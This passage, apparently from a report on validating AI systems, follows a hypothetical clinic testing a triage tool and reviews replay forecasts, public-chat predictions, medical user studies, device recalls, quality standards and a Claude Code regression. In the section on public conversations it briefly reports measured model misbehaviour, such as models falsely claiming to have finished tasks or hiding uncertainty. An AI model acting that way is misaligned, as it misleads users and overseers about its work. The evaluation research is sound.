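That result is encouraging, but the same model, GPT-5.4, served as both simulator and judge, and the researchers had refined the two against each other over eight rounds. A different judge might notice differences that GPT-5.4 overlooks. The original session is also less useful when the new model acts differently from the old one, which may well be when new kinds of misbehaviour appear. OpenAI has nevertheless extended the method to later releases. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, an analyst firm's report, describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol. Simulation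 errors matter less for a comparison like this than for a forecast of an exact rate, provided they affect both models alike.

A forecast also covers only the harms that somebody has defined. OpenAI ran the same graders before and after release, so a harm that the graders overlook would be missing from both the forecast and the measured rate, and comparing the two would not reveal it. The automated search for new misbehaviour is meant to find such harms, but the only evidence that it works is one fairly common behaviour, found in retrospect. The search also looked only for misaligned conduct, so it might have missed bad medical advice caused by error rather than misalignment.

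Replays can also miss failures simply because they are rare. OpenAI doesn't expect its replays to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million. Developers still need people to look for such failures deliberately.

### Testing with public conversations

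Replay requires conversations that OpenAI holds and outsiders can't see. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, examined whether outsiders could instead use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Researchers gathered it in 2023 and 2024 by giving people free access to older ChatGPT models if they agreed to have their conversations published. Sheahan and Carroll, who work at OpenAI, replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five newer OpenAI models, then compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour with those in private data.

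The public conversations gave rough predictions, about 95% of which were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. For the three models that both approaches covered, the average error was a factor of 2.4 with public conversations and 1.75 with recent private ones. An outsider using WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given way would have been right 64% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. This is accurate enough to distinguish common problems from rare ones, but not to check a limit as tight as the clinic's.

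Outsiders usually can't read a model's reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned conduct only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, though the effect was much larger for judging whether a model had concealed its uncertainty. The six kinds of misbehaviour most connected with agents, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, had prediction errors about 37 times as large as the rest. WildChat contains little material of that sort, and two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages.

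Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of those models had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates elaborate scenarios to provoke serious misconduct, and the two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models. This is strong convergent validity, but it's unclear whether both tests measure a tendency towards serious misconduct or mostly reflect everyday faults such as making things up, and Sheahan and Carroll leave the question open. They also note that their judge, an OpenAI model, may have favoured its own company's models. Another judge produced almost the same order, but it was also an OpenAI model.

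An outside auditor who uses WildChat on another company's model has no private data to check the forecasts against, so the error rates found for OpenAI's models may not apply. The clinic is better placed to test its own system, because it has its patients' messages and can replay them with every version the supplier offers.

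## Trying the system with its users and in its setting

Replaying stored messages shows which ones the system would mark, but a nurse decides what happens to the patient. Suppose the system misses only 0.8% of urgent messages, within the clinic's 1% limit. About seven in ten of its marks are false alarms, so after a few weeks the nurses may start dismissing marks too quickly. If they wrongly dismiss 4% of the urgent messages it marks and catch only half of the urgent ones it leaves unmarked, the system and nurses together will miss about 4.4%. That is more than the 3% the nurses miss today, so the system would have made care worse despite meeting the clinic's criterion for approval.

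### How people used a model that knew the answers

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of gap with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday health problems and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain each scenario. Participants then read one or two scenarios and said which health service they needed and which conditions had influenced that choice.

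The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each consulted a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and the National Health Service website. Each group supplied 600 responses.

When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using models, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

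The transcripts show that the models mentioned a relevant condition in conversation about 69% of the time, 26 percentage points less often than they did alone. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out something the model needed, and only seven of those users mentioned further symptoms later. The models were also sometimes inconsistent. When two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

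The larger loss, at least 34 points, came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The model suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions people gave in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is barely better than picking from the model's suggestions at random.

The gap in naming conditions may be overstated. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, which favours long answers, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. Choosing a course of action doesn't have this problem, since everyone picked one of five options. The gap on that task was about 12 points, and for Llama 3 it was not statistically significant. Participants were also only imagining that they were ill.

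Tests without human participants would not have revealed the problem. Bean and colleagues gave the models exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% where people using it scored below 20%. They also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients did better than real people, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and the scenarios that were difficult for them were not the ones that were difficult for real people. A supplier's good results with simulated patients therefore do not show how well real patients will do.

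### Newer trials

The study ran from August to October 2024, so the models it used are now several generations old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but think it is unclear whether people will get better results with them. Trials published since then are more encouraging, though none repeats the experiment with current models.

In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) studied people with real symptoms. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 Fitbit app users talked to one of five randomly assigned versions of a Google system. One version let the user lead the conversation, and the other four asked for more information before listing possible diagnoses. Those four were on average 28% more accurate than the user-led version. This supports the view that people often don't know which symptoms to mention and that software can ask about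 them.

The trial provides less evidence about the larger loss in the UK study. Breda and colleagues checked whether the system's five best guesses included the diagnosis a participant had received from a health professional, not what the participant understood or did next. Only 1,228 of the 13,917 participants reported such a diagnosis. The system also did better than doctors who read the same conversations, but those doctors couldn't ask their own questions.

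*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) has a similar limitation. Google Health offered 5,960 US adults either a plain chatbot or one of two agents that led them through preparing for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive, and people who used the agents were more likely to feel prepared. But participants answered the survey straight after the conversation, so the results can't show whether their appointments went better.

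The largest improvement was among users with medical training. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 34 students with a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for 34 students without one. Medical students are better able than the public to recognise which details of a case matter. A Chinese trial, registered as *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, is closer to the UK comparison. It enrolled 6,360 people to compare AI assistance with ordinary internet search. It finished in July 2025, but its results do not appear to have been published.

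These trials suggest that the clinic should ask patients a few questions when they write, such as whether they have any numbness or trouble breathing, because the system can't recognise a symptom that a patient doesn't think to mention. The questions would change the messages patients send, though, so the clinic would have to measure the miss rate again.

### Trusting the system too much or too little

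People can also misjudge when to follow a system. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors who assess skin conditions made 736 pairs of decisions with the help of a language model. Some of the model's answers or citations were wrong, which the study invitation had not mentioned. The doctors became more accurate overall but also relied on the model when they shouldn't have. A clinic that looked only at average accuracy would see the improvement and miss the new errors.

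*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Kenya of software that used GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes during a consultation and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts, which signal a critical concern, and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the clinician's response justified in 284. Testing the advice alone would have given the tool a score of about 92%, but would not have shown that clinicians usually didn't follow the advice in full.

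The clinic can look for both problems by giving its nurses stored messages with some marks deliberately wrong. If the nurses overlook more of the unmarked urgent messages than they do when there are no marks, they are relying on the system too much. If they dismiss correct marks, they trust it too little. Doing this with live messages would be indefensible, because a patient might go untreated.

### When local patients differ

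A system can also do worse in a new place even if everyone there uses it properly. The best-known medical example is a model that Epic supplied with its electronic health records to hundreds of US hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. The area under the curve is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without, so random guessing would score 0.5.

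In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong and colleagues compared the model's scores with the records of 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. The area under the curve was 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and at an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 1,709 of them (67%). It would have raised an alert in 6,971 stays, about one in eight of which involved sepsis.

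The results were even less favourable when compared with what the hospital's staff already did. Only 183 of the cases that the model caught involved patients who had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

Epic objected that the researchers had not first tuned the model to the hospital, as it expected customers to do. In October 2022 the health news outlet STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model, changing its inputs and its definition of when sepsis begins. Epic had also begun recommending that hospitals train the model on their own data before using it with patients. The 2021 figures describe an old version at one hospital and are weak evidence about the current product. But any hospital with good records could have done the same check before turning on the alerts.

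### From expert review to a randomised trial

The clinic has five main ways to validate the system for its own use. Each is closer to ordinary care than the last and usually costs more.

| Method | What the clinic does | What it can establish | Main cost | When it is ethical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | Doctors judge a sample of the system's marks | Whether the marks are medically sound | Doctors' hours | Nearly always, if the clinic protects patients' privacy |
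| User study | Nurses work through stored messages with and without marks | Whether nurses understand the marks and when they trust them | Nurses' hours and realistic material | When nurses consent and no patient's care depends on the answers |
| Silent trial | The system marks live messages, but nurses don't see the marks | Error rates with local patients and the clinic's own software | Connecting the system and labelling messages | When care stays the same and someone acts on any danger found |
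| Limited pilot | A few nurses use the marks while colleagues still check every message | Effects on workload and routine, and common problems nobody foresaw | Doing the work twice | When earlier results are good and the clinic can stop at once |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides which nurses use the system | Whether the system changes outcomes | Months of work, many patients and independent oversight | When it is uncertain which way of working is better |

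Randomisation doesn't by itself make a trial realistic. The UK study of 1,298 people was randomised, but it was still a user study because nobody in it was seeking care for the illness described. It can show that using a model changed the participants' answers, but not what the same people would do at home with chest pain.

Expert review can take longer than people expect. Breda and colleagues needed more than 250 hours of clinicians' time to annotate 517 conversations, or about half an hour each. Reviewing the clinic's short messages would be quicker.

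In a silent trial, messages arrive through the real software, at real speed, with whatever faults the connection has, and even a good replay can lack these conditions. The nurses miss about 0.7 urgent messages a day, so in 15 days the system would probably mark around ten that they had overlooked. The clinic can't leave those patients waiting in order to keep the trial silent, so a doctor should look the same day at every message that the system marks and the nurses do not. This doesn't distort the system's miss rate, but the clinic must record what the nurses decided before the doctor stepped in.

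The colleagues who check every message during a pilot protect patients but also make the pilot less realistic. Nurses who know that somebody will catch their mistakes may take less care than they would alone, or more if they feel watched. A pilot without a comparison group also can't separate the system's effect from the season's. If the clinic misses fewer urgent messages in June than it did in January, the end of the flu season may be the reason. Before the pilot starts, the clinic should decide what would make it stop the pilot, for example one missed stroke or two days on which nurses couldn't get through the marked messages.

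Only a randomised trial can deal with the season properly, since nurses with and without the system work through the same weeks. The clinic should assign nurses, not messages, to the two groups, because a nurse who has learned from the marks can't forget what they learned when the next message has none. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in misses from 3% to 1%, the trial would need about 1,500 urgent messages, or just over two months' worth. Messages that the same nurse reads are not fully independent, and with the allowance the Kenyan trial made for this, the clinic would need 100 days.

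Effects on rarer outcomes take far longer to detect. If one urgent message in a thousand ended in serious harm and the system halved that rate, showing the reduction would take about 94,000 urgent messages, or 11 years at this clinic. Agweyu and colleagues faced the same difficulty in their trial of 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma who provide much of Kenya's primary care. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, such as a missed diagnosis or a return visit with unresolved symptoms within 14 days. Detecting modest changes in deaths and hospital admissions would have required more than 100,000 patients.

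Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the AI tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and between facilities, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the facilities' patients were split unevenly between the groups. One facility supplied 23% of the AI group and only 9% of the control group.

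The tool improved the notes, and experts were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate. The trial neither confirmed nor ruled out a modest benefit to patients, though a hospital that relied on expert review alone might have concluded that they were better off. This was also a single trial in a well-run private network, using a model from 2025, so it cannot settle the question for other clinics or newer models.

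A randomised trial also involves safeguards. In this one, patients gave written consent, the trial excluded anyone who needed emergency treatment, and clinicians remained free to ignore the tool's advice. An independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping. Even so, a configuration error briefly gave some clinicians in the control group access to the tool, affecting 45 consultations. Few developers run such trials, as the title of *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* shows.

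### Recalls and missing clinical studies

If trying devices with patients catches faults, manufacturers should have to recall fewer of the devices they tried this way than of those they didn't. Two studies looked for this pattern in the US. Most AI-enabled medical devices there reach the market through FDA's 510(k) procedure, which requires a manufacturer to show that its product is substantially equivalent to an existing one but doesn't generally require a trial with patients.

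Lee, Kramer and colleagues reported in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (August 2025) that devices without published clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. Ren, Zheng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

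| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices studied | 950 | 903 |
| Recalled devices | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| What they analysed | Whether a device had any recall | Time from authorisation to recall |
| Comparison with devices that had a reported study | No reported validation: 2.8 times the odds of recall | Information about a study missing: 1.39 times the hazard of recall |
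| 95% interval | 1.6 to 4.7 | 0.84 to 3.52 |

Lee and colleagues also report 182 recall events, which can make the problem look three times as large as it is because they counted each pairing of a recall with a device. A recall that covered three devices counted as three events, and so did three recalls of one device. Ren and colleagues counted each device at most once. When recalled devices are counted this way in both studies, the totals still differ by 17. Lee and colleagues searched the recall records in November 2024, while Ren and colleagues stopped at the end of August and so had 47 fewer devices, but three months seem too short to explain all 17. Ren and colleagues took their devices from an earlier study, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, and the two teams may have matched products to recalls differently.

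Neither study can prove that validation prevents recalls, because manufacturers were not randomly assigned to validate their devices. A company that pays for a clinical study may also write better software. Widely used devices give people more chances to notice a fault, and neither analysis adjusted for how many units were in use. This could partly explain why publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in the first study but accounted for 92% of the recall events. Some recalls have causes that a study of diagnostic accuracy would be unlikely to catch, such as physical hazards. A faulty device may also have no recalls because nobody monitors it closely.

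Tinglong Dai, who co-wrote the first study, nevertheless told MedTech Dive that the lack of required clinical studies was "one of the most important drivers of the recalls". The study shows an association strong enough to take seriously, but it does not show that the lack of required studies was a major cause. It adjusted for the type of company, the clinical specialty and the period of clearance, but not for whether a device included hardware. Ren and colleagues found that combining software with hardware was associated with 4.45 times the hazard of recall, a much stronger association than the one for missing information about studies.

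Ren and colleagues' evidence about clinical studies is weaker than their conclusion suggests. A hazard ratio of 1.39 means that, at any given time, a device not yet recalled was 39% more likely to be recalled if information about clinical studies was missing. The interval runs from a hazard 16% lower to one 3.5 times as high, so it includes the possibility of no difference. They treated a factor as increasing the risk if their model gave at least an 80% probability that it did. This standard allows up to a 20% chance that the factor has no effect or lowers the risk, and they considered more than 30 factors. The comparison also depends on only 26 recalled devices, 13 with missing information and 13 with a clinical study.

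The unadjusted difference is larger. Manufacturers recalled 2.6% of devices with a clinical study, 7.2% of those with missing information and 7.8% of those without a study. Part of the difference may come from hardware and other factors. But the statistical method is designed to pull uncertain effects towards zero, so the drop to 1.39 doesn't show that the rest of the difference was spurious.

"Missing" here means that the public documents didn't show whether anyone had done a study. Ren and colleagues list this among the factors associated with recall, but not a confirmed absence of a study, which should matter at least as much if validation prevents recalls. Their model also includes safety notices and fault reports from after authorisation. A manufacturer often issues a safety notice as part of the same corrective action as the recall, so the notice is hardly an independent warning. If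 poor validation leads to faults, adjusting for fault reports could also hide some of its effect.

Lee and colleagues suggest that clearances could lapse unless manufacturers supply confirmatory data. If the FDA introduced such a rule for some types of device before others, researchers could compare how recalls changed in each group. This comparison would provide much better evidence about whether validation prevents recalls, because the rule, rather than the manufacturer's caution, would determine which devices were validated.

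## What quality management adds

The supplier may change the system before the clinic finishes testing it. Without stored messages, the test in other languages takes 100 days, and a supplier that updates its software monthly would release three new versions in that time. The clinic could refuse the updates, but then it would not get corrections for the failures its testers had found.

A quality management system is an organisation's documented responsibilities and procedures for building, changing, checking and correcting its products. A test result describes one version at one time. If the supplier has good procedures and follows them, the clinic also has some reason to expect versions it hasn't tested to be sound. Later versions need these procedures because changes often introduce faults, as they did in most of the software recalls the FDA analysed.

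Suppose one update in ten introduces a serious fault. Over a year of monthly updates, a supplier that checked nothing would have a 72% chance of releasing at least one. If its checks caught 80% of the faults, the chance would be about 22%. The clinic can't measure the share caught, because it sees only what the supplier releases, but it can use the supplier's records to calculate an upper limit. If developers found 40 faults before release and customers later found 10 more, the checks caught at most 80%, since some faults may still be undiscovered.

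### Tracing one missed message

*prEN 18286*, an October 2025 draft standard from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, sets out in detail what a quality management system for AI should contain. The final text may differ. To understand the draft's parts, suppose a nurse discovers that the system failed to mark a Polish message about chest pain, and the clinic tells the supplier.

Under the draft, the supplier must investigate whether its system caused a serious incident. It must report any such incident to the authorities within 10 days if somebody died, and within 15 days in most other cases. It may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

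The supplier then looks up which version the clinic was running. The draft requires providers to link each version to its documentation and to every business they supplied with it, and recommends linking it to the models and datasets it contains. These records let the supplier rerun the message under the same conditions and warn other clinics that use the same version. Otherwise, it might try the message on a newer version, get the right answer and close the complaint.

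The supplier also needs to know which test should have caught the fault. CEN-CENELEC wants every requirement to be unambiguous and possible to verify or validate, and every test plan to include limits for an acceptable result. If the supplier has recorded which tests belong to which requirement, it can trace the limit on misses in other languages to the relevant tests and their data. In this case, the data records show that all the Polish test messages were machine-translated from English and had none of the slang or dropped accents found in real messages.

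The version records show a second cause. The company that provides the underlying language model had replaced it with a newer one, and the clinic's supplier hadn't noticed. Under the draft, providers are expected to choose their own suppliers by written criteria, monitor them and control what those suppliers deliver. The clinic's supplier could insist on notice of any change to the model, and rerun a fixed set of messages every day to catch changes made without notice.

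Corrective action means removing the cause of a fault so that it does not recur. Making the system mark this one message correctly would leave both causes in place. The supplier replaces the translated messages with real ones, checks whether its Turkish and Arabic tests have the same weakness, and later verifies that the fix worked.

A fix can cause new faults, so it goes through change control. Someone records what will change and why, works out which requirements the change could affect, repeats the tests for those requirements and approves the release. For the Polish fix, the repeated tests should cover false alarms and results in English. Someone other than the fix's author should review it, because the author has already missed any faults it contains.

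Some months later, an auditor picks twenty complaints at random and checks whether each has a recorded cause, a tested remedy and a named person who approved it. If three don't, the supplier isn't following its own procedures. If all twenty do, up to 14% of all complaints could still lack at least one of these, by the same calculation as for missed messages. The audit also doesn't show that the system now recognises chest pain in Polish, which would have to be tested.

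### How Claude Code got worse

Claude Code is a program in which Anthropic's AI models write and edit software. In March 2026, users began to complain that its work had gotten worse. According to Fortune (2026), some cancelled their subscriptions, and a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

In April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints about Claude Code to three changes in the software around the models. Companies that called the models directly from their own programs were unaffected, so a test of the models alone would not have revealed the problem.

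| Change | In effect | Anthropic's checks before release | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowering the default reasoning effort from high to medium, to shorten waits | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks | Users preferred better results |
| Deleting older reasoning once when a user resumed a session after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April | Code reviews, automated tests and use by staff found no fault | A bug deleted reasoning at every later turn, so the model lost track of why it had made its choices |
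| Telling the model to write at most 25 words between actions and usually 100 in a final answer | 16 to 20 April | Several weeks of tests found no decline | A broader set of tests later found a 3% drop on one evaluation |

The first change was a failure of validation, because Anthropic's tests had detected the loss of quality but the company misjudged how much its users would mind. More tests of the same kind would not have helped. Users could switch back to high effort, and Anthropic made the setting more prominent, but most users kept the default.

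The bug in the second change appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One ran only inside Anthropic, and the other changed how the program displayed the model's reasoning, which hid the bug in most sessions. The company took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

Idle sessions, which Anthropic describes as a corner case, were routine for at least one customer. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 sessions he had left open and estimated that he spent more time prompting in old sessions than in new ones. One experienced developer doesn't represent all users, but his habits suggest that the operational profile in Anthropic's tests differed from that of some customers.

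A decline as small as the one from the third change is easy to miss. Suppose a program completes 80% of its test tasks and a change lowers that to 77%. A tester would need about 2,900 tasks for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. Running both versions on the same tasks would reduce that number, but a test with a few hundred tasks could still easily miss the drop.

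The changes were also hard to trace because each affected different users at different times. Together they looked like a general but inconsistent decline, and Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish this from ordinary variation in feedback. Neither its tests nor its own use of the product initially reproduced the faults. Anthropic says that specific, reproducible examples from users made it possible to find them. Its engineers identified the harmful instruction by removing lines from the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives) and measuring the effect of each removal.

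InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes how one user, Stella Laurenzo, audited 6,852 session files and found that Claude Code was increasingly editing code without studying it first. The symptoms fit Anthropic's explanation, though it does not confirm every claim in the audit.

Anthropic also had its automated code reviewer re-examine the faulty changes. Given all the relevant code, the reviewer found the bug when it used the newer model Opus 4.7, but not when it used Opus 4.6. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because Anthropic already knew that these changes contained a bug and did not report how often the reviewer wrongly flags sound ones.

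Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact version that customers have. It also said it would run a broad set of tests for each model on every change to the system prompt, and that engineers would continue to measure what each line does. For any change that might make the model's work worse, it would add more tests, a waiting period and a gradual release.

Of Anthropic's promises, gradual release is the most likely to help with all three kinds of failure. If Anthropic had first given each change to a random 5% of users, those users would have complained more than the rest, and the company could have seen which change was responsible. The broader tests mainly target faults like the third. Whether the promises work depends on how consistently Anthropic keeps them, which its records of later changes could show.

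### Approving changes in advance

A regulator cannot review every update to a product that changes monthly, but it can approve some predictable changes in advance. Since December 2022, US law has allowed FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and release each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan.

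The clinic could ask its supplier for a similar plan. The plan might allow the supplier to retrain the system each month on newly labelled messages, as long as the new version passes an agreed test. Changing the definition of "urgent" or accepting photographs would fall outside the plan and need a new decision.

The test has to compare each version with a fixed limit as well as with the version before. Suppose the system starts out missing 0.5% of urgent messages, and the plan allows each update to be up to 0.1 percentage points worse than the last. After five updates the system could miss 1% and break the clinic's limit, even though each update followed the plan. The supplier also needs fresh test messages from time to time, or it will gradually fit the system to the old ones.

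CEN-CENELEC's draft included a comparable option, consisting of a description of the planned changes, a step-by-step procedure and an assessment of the changes' impact, including their cumulative effect. Under the EU AI Act, a change that the provider planned in its initial assessment does not count as a "substantial modification". Like FDA's plans, this gives providers a reason to think about changes early.

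### Three regimes

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard issued in December 2023, applies to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. It requires the organisation to set objectives, assess risks and effects on people, choose controls, audit itself and correct problems. The organisation can pay an outside body to certify that it meets these requirements. The outside body's auditors assess the management system, not the accuracy of a particular product. Because organisations set their own objectives, two certified suppliers could have very different limits on missed messages.

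Article 17 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI to have a quality management system. The system must cover design, testing, data, risk, suppliers, incidents, responsibilities and the monitoring that Article 72 requires after release. Legislators postponed this requirement, along with other high-risk obligations, to December 2027 or August 2028.

The standard meant to help providers comply arrived late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to an October 2026 update to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, lists the delay in preparing standards among the reasons compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

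According to Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, EN 18286 was adopted on 12 July 2026 and took effect on 14 October, when the EU's Official Journal published the decision recognising it. EU law now presumes that a provider who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first harmonised standard for the Act.

According to European Parliament Research, the standards for high-risk AI other than the one on quality management were still in development in October, including those on risk management and accuracy. For now, a provider can gain a legal presumption that its procedures comply, but not that its system's accuracy does. Providers may also show compliance with Article 17 without following the quality management standard.

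An assessment under Article 17 mainly covers process. According to Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, assessors examine the quality management system's documentation, the procedures that keep it effective, and proposed changes to it, and surveillance continues afterwards. For most stand-alone high-risk uses, the Act lets providers carry out the assessment themselves. Other articles set requirements for the product, such as the thresholds in Article 9(8).

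The European standard also uses "quality" in a narrow sense. The law firm CMS notes that in the draft, quality means complying with the law and protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, not satisfying customers. By this definition, the first Claude Code change would probably not have been a quality problem, although customers complained about it for weeks.

US bank regulators pay more attention to the individual model. On 17 April 2026, three agencies replaced their 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026). It covers quantitative models based on statistical, economic or financial theory, such as one that predicts which borrowers will default. Three of its ideas would also be useful to the clinic.

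Checking **conceptual soundness** means examining how developers designed the model, what they assumed and which data they chose. Suppose the supplier had trained its system to predict which messages nurses answered fastest, on the assumption that nurses answer urgent messages first. At this clinic, nurses read messages in order of arrival, so response time is almost unrelated to urgency. A reviewer could find this flaw without running a test. When the theory behind a model is hard to evaluate, the agencies suggest alternatives such as comparing the model with others.

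**Outcomes analysis** compares a model's output with what happened afterwards. A bank that predicted defaults on 2% of its loans would check how many borrowers defaulted. The clinic could look up which patients went to an emergency department within two days of sending a message that the system had not marked as urgent. This might reveal urgent messages that the doctors who labelled the test data also missed.

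**Effective challenge** is critical review by people with the expertise to find faults, enough independence to be objective, and enough influence to get changes made. The person the clinic authorised to block a release has that influence, but an analyst whose report of a serious flaw can be ignored by managers does not.

The guidance is not binding. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticise a bank just for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads a bank to break the law or operate unsafely.

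The agencies also left out generative and agentic AI, which they describe as "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the three agencies, announced a plan to ask banks for information about their use of such systems. The exclusion depends on the technology, not on its use. A bank that replaced a conventional fraud detector with a language model would move outside the guidance, even though each missed fraud would cost just as much. The agencies still expect banks to choose suitable controls for excluded systems under their general risk management.

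| | ISO/IEC 42001 | Article 17 and EN 18286 | SR 26-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it is for | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI | Providers of high-risk AI in the EU | Mainly large US banks |
| Status in December 2026 | Voluntary standard, open to certification | Standard in force; the legal duty starts in December 2027 or August 2028 | Non-binding guidance, in effect since April |
| What it asks for | Objectives, risk and impact assessments, controls, audits | Documented procedures from design to withdrawal, including tests with set limits | Validation of each model, monitoring, independent challenge |
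| Process or product | Process | Process, with product requirements elsewhere in the Act | Both |
| Generative AI | Covered | Covered if the use is high-risk | Excluded |

### Paperwork and products

A supplier can write excellent procedures, pass an audit and still sell a poor product. It may have a reason to seek certification without improving the product, since a certificate can win customers either way. Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certification in January 2025, and Claude Code's quality declined the following year.

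Research on older standards gives this worry some support. In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) studied nearly 1,000 companies in California, comparing those that adopted ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, with similar ones that did not. The adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales and employment grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

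Terlaak and King (2006), in *The Effect of Certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard*, followed US manufacturing plants over 11 years. Certified plants grew faster, and the effect was larger where buyers found it harder to learn about suppliers. This suggests that part of the benefit came from reassuring customers. The study can't settle whether certification improves products, especially AI products, because it didn't measure how often the plants' products failed and because better-run companies may have been more likely to seek certification.

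Supporters of quality management can reply that process evidence is meant to supplement product tests. The clinic can use both with little extra work. Once its doctors have labelled 299 urgent messages, it can keep them secret and test every update on them. An update that raised the miss rate to 5% would miss about 15 of them, and the clinic could refuse to install it. The clinic would learn little from the same messages about a rise from 0.5% to 1%, or about a failure that affects eight patients a year. For those, it depends more on how carefully the supplier checks its own changes.

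The supplier's records are better evidence of that care than a certificate. The clinic could ask to see the last update the supplier decided not to release, what was wrong with it and who stopped it. A supplier that has released every update it built may have exceptional developers, but more likely its checks rarely find problems or nobody acts on what they find.

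## Deciding whether to release

Suppose the clinic has finished its tests. Over 15 days of ordinary messages, the system marked all 299 urgent messages in English and all 45 in other languages, and it wrongly marked 5% of the non-urgent ones. Someone must now decide whether nurses may use it.

*R-BED* recommends recording the test result, the assessment of the evidence and the decision separately, so that none is mistaken for another. For messages in other languages, the test result is no misses in 45 urgent messages. The assessment is that the true miss rate could still be as high as 6.4%, so the claim that it is below 1% is "unresolved", meaning neither refuted nor safe to assume. The decision is what the clinic does in response. Richard and colleagues also separate evaluating a system from deciding to field it. The fielding decision also depends on need, cost and schedule, and someone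 outside the test organisation usually makes it.

Separate records make it easier to see what people disagree about. More testing could settle whether summer messages resemble winter ones, but not how many missed messages the clinic should tolerate.

### An assurance case for the clinic

An assurance case sets out in writing the assessment's main claim and everything that claim depends on. The clinic's main claim might be that the tested version is acceptable for marking urgent messages in English until 31 October, within the clinic's own message software and with nurses still reading the unmarked messages later the same day. The claim is deliberately narrow because test evidence supports narrow claims better than broad ones, as Richard and colleagues found for agents.

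The first draft of the case, with invented results from a pilot, might look like this.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Assumption | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
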